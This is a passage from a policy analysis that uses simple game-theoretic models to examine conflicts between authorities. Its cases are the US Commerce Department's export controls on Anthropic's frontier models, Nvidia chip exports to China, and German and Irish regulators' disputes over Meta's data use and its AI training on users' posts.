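This is a clear example of a cross-effect. Commerce's order required a licence for foreign access, but it also determined whether American hospitals, software companies and government agencies could use the models. In the earlier game between a safety authority and a trade authority, the strength of the cross-effect was a fixed number, k. Here Anthropic could have reduced it in advance by verifying nationality when people signed up. The same order would then have hurt far fewer Americans, though every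 user would have lost some privacy and convenience.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the domestic shutdown was intentional, because officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models entirely. The unsuccessful request for a pause supports this, since a pause would have affected Americans too. If so, Commerce used export control in place of a power it didn't have. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. This is also consistent with the argument, since it gave the government some control over who got the model first. However, Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may have helped Anthropic politically by making the harm from the order obvious to everyone.

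The legal basis was doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user receives only answers, never the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce's own rules exclude ordinary compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it. Commerce's best reply is that foreign laboratories can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

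### A licence in all but name

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Trump put off signing on 21 May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The signed version allowed up to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

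The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the June letter as the mandatory clearance that the order had ruled out. This is a fair criticism of policy but not quite right legally. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence. That clause limits how officials may read the order, but it doesn't remove powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in the export-control statute.

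On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, so the arrangement is voluntary only in name. In August, the administration reportedly completed the framework for these reviews but didn't publish it.

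A government request to wait for approval can work like a licensing requirement even if the company is legally free to refuse. Suppose an immediate release is worth 10 to a developer, and a release after a few weeks' wait for approval is worth 8. If the government forces the developer to withdraw the model, the outcome is worth −5 because of angry customers and lost sales. Releasing without approval is then worth 10 − 15p, where p is the chance of a forced withdrawal, so it is better than waiting only if p is below about 13%. One forced withdrawal may be enough to convince a developer that the chance is higher.

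Critics disagree about what is wrong with this system. The R Street Institute mainly objects to any government control of releases, and warns that a future administration could use it against any company it dislikes. Transformer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that Commerce acted after the release, without a formal test or a published threshold. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

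An export licence is also a poor substitute for a safety licence because it depends on the user's nationality. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could use the model but a British official working to protect hospitals could not. The August reviews reportedly exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify, although an executive briefed on the policy objected that such models can be just as dangerous.

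### Documented and predicted losses

There is reasonably good evidence that the Commerce order, which was meant to protect government systems, took a tool away from some of the people defending them. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. An American official also said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost the model. How much this weakened their defences is unknown, since the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

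American allies also lost access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost access within days. The order surprised governments in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The R Street Institute argues that the order gives other countries a reason to develop their own AI or look for other partners. That forecast is plausible but would take years to test.

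The Pentagon's ban had measurable costs for contractors. Judge Lin's order describes how a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. Anthropic, a party to the case, estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Lin's temporary order in March prevented much of that harm, so nobody can check the estimate against actual results.

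The losses to other exporters are the least certain. The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Companies combine chips, software and models into packages for allied countries, and those selected get faster export-licence reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic help with foreign governments. Applications closed on 30 June, the same day Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Companies therefore had to prepare most of their bids while one part of the department was blocking the kind of product another part was promoting.

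Industry sources told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the order showed that officials no longer took the export strategy seriously. Neither he nor the industry sources named a lost sale or a withdrawn application. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, suggested that the episode might be a one-off and that the programme was still attractive, though companies would need a backup in case a supplier became unavailable. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation against national security.

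### Separate offices, a change of mind or retaliation

The contradictions look at first like a Nash outcome between separate offices. The Pentagon wanted suppliers that accepted its terms, the NSA wanted the best model for its work, and Commerce wanted to keep a dangerous tool from foreign rivals. Each controlled a different instrument. The best evidence for this reading is the harm to the NSA, which someone deciding for both the Pentagon and Commerce probably wouldn't have chosen.

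But the president can give orders to all of these authorities, so they weren't independent in the way that a central bank and a treasury often are. In February, agencies began removing Claude within hours of Trump's post. The June order also involved the White House, which had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause. Commerce and the Air Force each abandoned their decisions within weeks, whereas a Nash outcome should be stable. The White House could have coordinated the agencies at any time, and it has since set up a task force on AI.

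The Pentagon's ban with an exception for the NSA can be explained without two competing authorities. Suppose that making an example of Anthropic is worth 3 to the department because other suppliers then accept its terms. Losing Claude in ordinary offices reduces that benefit by 1, and losing Mythos at the NSA reduces it by another 4. A complete ban is worth 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, no ban is worth 0, and a ban that spares the NSA is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so even a single decision-maker would choose the contradictory policy. This would be the same problem as the export office's promise of a narrow licence in the small game earlier. Threatening a complete ban is useful until the supplier refuses, but carrying it out in full then hurts the authority that made the threat.

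A change of mind at the top fits the June events better. Trump had already revised the executive order after lobbying, and Amazon's warning supplied a new reason to act between 2 and 12 June. The official who spoke to Axios expected the lockdown to last a few weeks, and it did. The administration also restricted OpenAI's next release, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But a change of mind doesn't explain the supply chain risk designation, which the Pentagon reaffirmed in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*) and was still defending in September.

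The evidence for retaliation is strongest for the decisions of February and March. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their announcements, and Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons it was a risk. The Pentagon raised no concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael would probably not have kept negotiating if he had expected sabotage.

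The Pentagon replies that it would have designated a company as a security risk even if it had refused the clause quietly. A national security directive of 5 June gives this some support, because it requires agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology. Such a general rule suggests that the government cares about the terms and not only about one critic. But the directive came three months after the designation, and some policy experts regard it as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Ending a contract is also much milder than designating a company as a security risk.

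The case that the June order was retaliation rests mainly on unequal treatment. The R Street Institute points out that the same technique reportedly worked on GPT-5.5, yet Commerce imposed no similar controls on OpenAI. The difference could also reflect the companies' behaviour, since OpenAI agreed to limit its next release and Anthropic declined to pause. Records of what officials knew about GPT-5.5 in June would help to distinguish between these explanations. It would also help to see how the government treated a company that refused the same request while on good terms with the administration, or a supplier that rejected the "all lawful uses" clause without publicly criticising the Pentagon.

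## Chip exports to China: security and trade decided in one department

An obvious remedy for contradictions like the one between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department over Anthropic is to make one official responsible for both security and trade, as American export controls already do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China, has to weigh both security and competitiveness, and it answers to a Commerce Secretary who also promotes American exports. Even so, between April 2025 and November 2026 the government tightened, loosened and again tightened its controls on AI chips, mainly Nvidia's, the leading maker.

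### How a licence application moves

The Defense, Energy and State departments may also review any licence application, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear ones and State at foreign policy. If they disagree, the dispute moves up through a fixed series of bodies.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
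|---|---|---|---|
| First check | The bureau, which can also refer the application | 9 | 9 |
| Review by the other departments | The bureau, if all agree | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
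| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

Ninety days is also the legal limit for settling an application or sending it to the president, although the clock stops while officials check a buyer or wait for the applicant's answers. A department that wants to refuse a licence must give its legal reasons within 30 days, or the bureau assumes that it has no objection. In the permit models, by contrast, an office could block a firm by doing nothing.

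Commerce has more influence than its one vote among four departments suggests. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, described its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. The chair is supposed to decide like a neutral judge. If the Advisory Committee's four departments then split two to two, the chair's decision stands. So if the chair has approved a sale and Commerce supports it, the other three departments must all vote against it to reverse the decision. Defense has no veto, but its secretary can take the dispute as far as the president.

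Kim reports that only about 1% of applications reached the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to a second committee. Kim defends the process and rejects the belief that officials routinely ignore Defense. The low numbers fit that view, but departments may also appeal rarely because they expect to lose. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the government keeps the discussions confidential and tells applicants only the result.

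Congress has had doubts about the process for years. The export-control statute of 2018, reproduced on govinfo, required the president to review whether the process served national security. An amendment that Kim thought would let one agency dominate the process failed in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* traces similar complaints to at least 2007, when Congress's auditors criticised poor coordination between the export-control agencies.

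The committees only apply the rules to particular sales. Kim recalls that officials usually advised a department that disliked an outcome to get the regulation changed. Whoever writes the rules therefore acts first, and the reviewing departments follow. All the big decisions about Nvidia's chips were rule changes.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, which halted exports. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes how the administration reversed this decision three months later. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The revenue share was hard to justify on security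 grounds, because it did not make the chips less useful to a foreign army.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. The deal also covered AMD's comparable MI325X. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House committees on 1 December 2026 that he had countered Trump's initial request for 50% with 15% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

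The bureau put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such sales, and they now judge them case by case. To qualify, an exporter must certify several things:

- Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that their chips need.
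- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

The testing condition also made the money easier to collect. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this class. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it falls on imports not intended for use in the United States. Nvidia's chips are mostly made abroad, so those bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, and the tariff applies when they do. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably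 why the government taxes the chips as imports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips, but taxing chips that leave again can do little to reduce that dependence.

The bureau made this change without advance notice or public comment, because the export-control statute exempts it from both requirements. Officials can replace export rules overnight, so the rules are a weak commitment.

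### What each side wants

Supporters of tight controls argue that advanced chips would give Chinese companies and the Chinese government the processing power for more capable AI and for military uses, and that conditions on a sale help only if someone enforces them. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble servers containing H200s. If the report is right, the customer checks in the January rule were weaker in practice than as written.

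Supporters of sales argue that they help the American economy. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump's prediction that the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Kim's article argues more carefully that if a buyer can easily get a substitute, refusing a licence hurts the American seller and helps a foreign rival without depriving the buyer of anything. Kim also counts a healthy industry as part of national security, so people on this side don't accept that they are giving up security for trade.

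The two sides disagree mainly about how easily Chinese buyers could replace American chips. Smuggling suggests that this isn't easy, because people seldom take legal risks for something they can buy at home. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips will provide 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and rented data centres abroad nearly a third, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

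The harder the chips are for China to replace, the more money sales bring in and the more risk they carry. If the chips are easy to replace, selling them earns little and refusing to sell them protects little. A department in charge of both trade and security will therefore probably find few sales that are both lucrative and harmless.

### Beijing's own permit

Chinese authorities must also consent to a sale, and for months they were the bigger obstacle. By 13 January, when the bureau posted its rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). The bureau was meanwhile licensing more buyers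 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

Chinese authorities let in the first H200s in August, case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but the company had to keep most of them outside the mainland. James connects this caution with China's drive for independence in semiconductors. Chinese officials thus seem to face a similar conflict, since their AI companies want the best chips and their chipmakers want customers.

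Either government can stop a sale, so this is concurrent competence across a border. While Beijing was the stricter of the two, the American loosening changed little, and the 25% share brought in almost no money because Nvidia sold so few chips. Sales then rose, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. If the 25% applied to all of that, the government's share was about $600 million. It would have been $360 million at Huang's 15% and $1.2 billion at Trump's 50%. But on 17 November the company announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

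### A Commerce rule written elsewhere

Administration officials were already at odds while shipments were still small. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. On 31 May the bureau confirmed that chips more advanced than the H200 needed a licence if the buyer's parent company was Chinese, even if the buyer was outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a loophole to close, so putting security and trade in one bureau had not produced an agreed reading of its rules.

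The dispute became public in November. Raw Story's *Trump's cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) relays an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up a rule meant to keep Nvidia's chips from China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged him over it. The administration disputes this. But *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 13 November Bessent publicly pointed to Lutnick's department, saying "Commerce has the pen".

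Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit their rules to another department. The bureau may have been acknowledging help, but after Bessent's remark the wording looks more like an attempt to avoid responsibility.

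The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The data-centre requirement could affect the H200s that Beijing wants kept offshore.

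Lutnick still has a great deal of influence over the result. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that he has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. In the model of a central bank and a treasury, an authority gained little by committing to a rule if the other could respond case by case. The Treasury and the National Security Council may likewise gain little from a rule that Commerce applies.

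The officials' positions don't always follow from their departments either. The Treasury pushed for the tighter rule, although a finance ministry might be expected to favour trade. On 20 November Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China were necessary, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the concern is the newest chips in foreign data centres. Merging the right two offices would be difficult, because the disagreement was partly between people rather than mandates.

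### What merging the aims changed

Putting both aims in one department makes compromise easier, because the department has no rival to push against. In the earlier game, the separate safety and trade authorities pushed each other to extremes. The January rule, with its cap and laboratory tests, is the kind of compromise they had trouble reaching.

But the result depends on how much weight the department gives to each aim. Suppose that a security official wants no H200s to go to China and a trade official wants 100,000 a year to go. A single department chooses the number x, in thousands, that minimises

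w × x² + (1 − w) × (100 − x)²,

where w is the weight on security. Its best choice is 100 × (1 − w). If w is 0.8, it allows 20,000 chips, and if w is 0.3, it allows 70,000. No statute fixes w, so a new secretary, a persuasive chief executive or a scandal can move it. Exports could then more than triple without any new evidence about how dangerous the chips are.

Changing course also increases the loss. When the two aims count equally, alternating between 20,000 and 70,000 chips gives the department an average loss of 3,150. A steady 45,000, the same average number of chips, gives 2,525. These figures leave out the cost to Nvidia and its customers of planning for rules that may not last.

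Putting security and trade in one department also makes the conflict between them harder to see. When two agencies disagree openly, Congress and the public can ask which is right. Commerce gave national security as a reason both for allowing H200 sales in January and for restricting remote access in November. The rules cover different things and don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of either couldn't tell how much weight Commerce had given trade. The conflict became visible only when another department took over the drafting.

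Some changes had causes other than the balance between security and trade. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal over reported links between Huang and a suspected Chinese spy. Huang lost his post but returned as chief executive after Trump lobbied Nvidia on his behalf. The Straits Times adds that the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections strengthened those in Washington who wanted tighter measures.

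### The second game, with China

Export rules are also part of the United States' negotiations with Beijing. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for President Biden's chip controls. These minerals are used in products from chips to military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. After Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in late 2025, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026.

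In this second game, an official who cared only about security might still loosen a chip rule. Suppose a tight rule adds 6 to American security, but losing Chinese minerals would subtract 10 by weakening the armed forces. The official would keep the rule only if the chance that China retaliates is below 60%. If the rule also costs 2 in lost sales, an official who counts trade as well would keep it only if the chance is below 40%. At a 70% chance of retaliation, both officials would drop the rule, so an observer can't tell from the decision to loosen it which aim prevailed.

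Bargaining with China probably accounts for much of the H20 reversal, which came during a trade war when Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, though, and the revenue share must have appealed to the White House for its own sake.

The H200 decision also came soon after the truce, but it was an odd concession to China because the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. Huang's testimony describes Trump negotiating over money with a company and calling the sales an "opportunity for the United States". Trade and revenue therefore seem to explain this decision better than diplomacy.

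Diplomacy is the weakest explanation for the November rule. The administration issued it in the week of Trump's visit to China, when officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A government that put the talks first would probably have waited, unless it wanted something to concede in them, so domestic pressure is the simpler explanation.

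Beijing protested that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. It still extended its suspension of the mineral ban on 24 November, a few days early. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further.

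A control that balances security against trade works best if companies and other departments can rely on it for years, whereas one used for bargaining is useful only if the president can relax it when he gets something in return. Lutnick's discretion under the November rule suits bargaining, and China's response will depend on how strictly he enforces the rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida in December, so the next change to the chip rules may depend more on that meeting than on the licensing committees' decisions.

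## Competition and privacy authorities in Europe: Meta's data and its use for AI

Germany's competition office and Ireland's privacy regulator both have power over Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. No one can order them to agree, whereas an American president can tell two departments to agree. In 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled which kind of authority must consult the other and whose view prevails. In 2025, Meta's plan to train AI on its users' posts led to disagreements that this ruling only partly covered.

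### A competition order based on privacy law

On 6 February 2019 Germany's competition office, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta (then called Facebook) from combining personal data from different sources without users' consent. Facebook's terms required users to let the company collect data about them from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps. The office called these terms an abuse of Meta's dominant position among social networks in Germany. Its main reason was that the data collection conflicted with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

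In Germany, the federal and regional data-protection commissioners enforce the GDPR, not the Bundeskartellamt. Meta's lead authority under the GDPR is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), because Meta has its main European base in Ireland. In October and November 2018 the Bundeskartellamt contacted the federal commissioner, the Hamburg commissioner and the DPC. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected.

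Meta disputed the overlap and appealed within a week. In March 2021 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority may judge compliance with the GDPR. If the Court of Justice had answered no, only a privacy authority could have acted on the breach, and in 2018 none of the three was investigating it.

### Who must consult whom

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), case C-252/21, allows a competition authority to find a breach of the GDPR, but only where it needs that finding to establish an abuse of a dominant position. The authority must also use its own legal powers to end the abuse. The judges reasoned that access to personal data has become an important part of competition between digital companies, so competition law would be less effective if competition authorities had to ignore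 privacy law.

No EU law set out how competition and privacy authorities should work together. The judges derived the rules from the duty of sincere cooperation in the Treaty on European Union, which requires national authorities to help one another carry out EU law.

| Situation | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| A privacy authority or the Court of Justice has already decided about the same or similar conduct | Accept the decision on the GDPR, then draw its own conclusions under competition law |
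| It is unsure how far such a decision reaches | Consult the privacy authority |
| A privacy authority is investigating the same or similar conduct | Consult, and settle whether to wait for the result |
| Nobody is investigating, but it suspects a breach | Consult, and settle whether to wait |
| The privacy authority has no objection, or doesn't reply within a reasonable time | Nothing more, so it may carry on |

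The privacy authority, in turn, must reply within a reasonable time, share information that would clear up the competition authority's doubts, and say whether it intends to start a joint procedure with other privacy authorities.

If the DPC had ruled that Meta could lawfully link Instagram data to Facebook accounts, the Bundeskartellamt could not have called the linking a breach of the GDPR, but it could still have argued that the linked data kept rivals out of the market. If the DPC had found a breach, the Bundeskartellamt would have had to accept that finding, but could have concluded that the linking had not harmed competition.

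The judges thought the letters of 2018 appeared to satisfy the duty, and left the Düsseldorf court to check.

### A leader that may stay silent

Under these rules, the privacy authority is the leader, as in a Stackelberg game. The competition authority still chooses the remedy, but it has less freedom than an ordinary follower because it can't overturn a privacy authority's finding on the GDPR. Leading is therefore a bigger advantage here than it was for the safety and trade authorities in the earlier model.

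The privacy authority can also decline to lead. The Court's rule treats its silence as permission for the competition authority to proceed, because otherwise every privacy authority could veto the competition authority's work without having to justify it. American export licensing also treats silence as permission, but it sets a fixed deadline.

How long a competition authority should wait for a privacy ruling depends on the harm to users in the meantime and the risk that an earlier order would contradict the ruling. Suppose Meta's terms do 2 units of harm to users each month, and an order issued before the ruling has a 30% chance of contradicting it, which would do 20 units of harm. Waiting then avoids 6 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile for up to three months. If the terms did more harm each month, a shorter wait would be justified.

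Only a formal decision by the privacy authority settles the GDPR question for the competition authority. A privacy authority that prefers to negotiate with a company may therefore have a reason to avoid issuing one if it fears that the decision would lead to a harsh competition order. The competition authority would still have to consult the privacy authority, but could eventually go ahead alone.

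The rules also don't cover cases where a privacy authority stays silent until the competition authority bans a practice, then rules that the practice was lawful. Unlike the leader in a Stackelberg game, who moves only before the follower, the privacy authority can still act after the competition authority and remove part of the ban's legal basis.

The ruling concerned national competition authorities, but Van de Waerdt (2023), in a commentary on the case, suggests that its reasoning could also apply to the European Commission. That would matter because the Commission took over much of this work.

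### How the Facebook case ended

The Bundeskartellamt closed its case on 10 October 2024, five years and eight months after its decision. Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the decision final. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), Meta had gradually agreed to a package of changes. Users can now keep Facebook and Instagram data apart through an "Accounts Centre" and refuse to let Facebook combine their data with data from outside websites. Meta still combines some data temporarily for security purposes.

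The office concedes that these measures don't remove every competition concern. It ended the case partly because other authorities now have suitable powers, especially under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission enforces against "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. Article 5(2) of the DMA, which draws on the Facebook case, forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from different services without valid consent. It became enforceable in March 2024.

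What counts as valid consent is partly a privacy question. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), reports the Court's ruling that users can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but that its dominance is an important factor and the company must prove they consented freely. The Commission and the privacy authorities therefore have to apply the same concept of consent to the same company, and a consultation rule is as useful to them as it was to the Bundeskartellamt.

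### Training AI on public posts

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on posts that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interests" rather than asking for consent. This ground in the GDPR applies if the company has a real and lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and users' interests don't outweigh it.

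Meta announced that it would begin AI training on 26 June 2024. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) objected, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024).

In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, for a formal opinion. The Board normally has eight weeks, but its chair extended the period because the subject was complex. The members adopted the opinion on 17 December. It gave general criteria for judging AI training and did not decide whether Meta's plan was lawful.

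Meta then revised the plan, and made further changes after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) collected comments from the other authorities. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and steps to remove identifying details from the data. The DPC didn't forbid the training, which was now due to start on 27 May 2025, but required Meta to report by October on whether the safeguards worked.

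The DPC also led here, but its role differed from that of the leader in the Facebook case. It led other privacy authorities that apply the same law, and it asked for their views before acting. The likely conflict was therefore over how strictly to apply shared rules, as with the state and federal bank examiners.

### Hamburg's emergency power

The Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, was stricter than the DPC. Days before the training was due to start, his office sent Meta a letter that could have opened an urgent procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR. This could have stopped Meta from training on users' older data in Germany for up to three months (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). The privacy group noyb reports that the Hamburg authority disclosed the step in open court in Cologne, at a hearing on a separate attempt to stop the training.

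On 27 May the authority dropped the procedure with the agreement of the other German privacy authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2025) gives three reasons: the Cologne court had by then ruled for Meta, the EU's authorities planned to evaluate the training together, and a halt in Germany alone wouldn't resolve their differences. Fuchs gave much the same reasons to Brandstätter (2025) in *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says*.

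This decision makes sense even if Fuchs hadn't changed his mind. Suppose a three-month halt is worth 1 to his authority, or 10 if the other authorities then make it permanent, and an open split with them subtracts 3. If p is the chance that they make the halt permanent, its net value is 10p + (1 − p) − 3, which is positive only when p is above about 22%. After the DPC's statement and the court's ruling, the chance probably looked smaller than that.

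HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from the Hamburg authority, explains that an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. Wrongly halting the training would have delayed Meta by three months, but wrongly allowing it could leave users with a loss that no later ruling can fully repair, particularly as other people can download and keep copies of Meta's Llama models. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave withdrawn data out of later training rounds so that the information would fade, which would help with new models but not with copies of old ones.

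### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent ban. The court held a hearing on 22 May, where it also heard the Hamburg authority, and refused the ban the next day. The ruling, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, shows that the court and the Hamburg authority agreed on more than the outcome suggests.

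| Question | Hamburg authority | Cologne court |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI training be a legitimate interest? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Meta need the data? | In principle, with doubts about items such as credit card numbers and number plates | Yes, since Meta removes some identifying details |
| From when should users have expected this use of their posts? | 27 May 2025 | 26 June 2024 |
| May Meta use older posts? | It considered an urgent halt | Yes, because users can object or make their posts private |

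The disagreement was mainly about old posts. The court accepted that users hadn't expected Meta to use them for AI, and that people who appear in someone else's posts often can't object. It still found that these interests didn't outweigh Meta's. It also saw no reason, in an urgent case, to depart from safeguards that the European authorities had worked out over several months. The Court of Justice's rules for competition authorities didn't apply to the Cologne court, but in practice it followed the DPC and the Board.

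The Cologne court's treatment of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is harder to defend. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, and the 2023 judgment in the Facebook case applied the ban even to a mixed dataset that contains a single sensitive item. The Cologne court held that, when AI training doesn't target sensitive data, the ban applies only once the affected person asks Meta to remove the data. It borrowed this idea from an earlier case about search engines. It also argued that the AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI, which would hardly be possible if nobody could train on large datasets.

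The practical concern is serious, since almost any large collection of posts will include something about someone's health. But the court itself noted that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the Act's aims are a weak reason to read the GDPR more narrowly. The court left open whether to refer the question to the Court of Justice in the main proceedings.

### What it means to combine data

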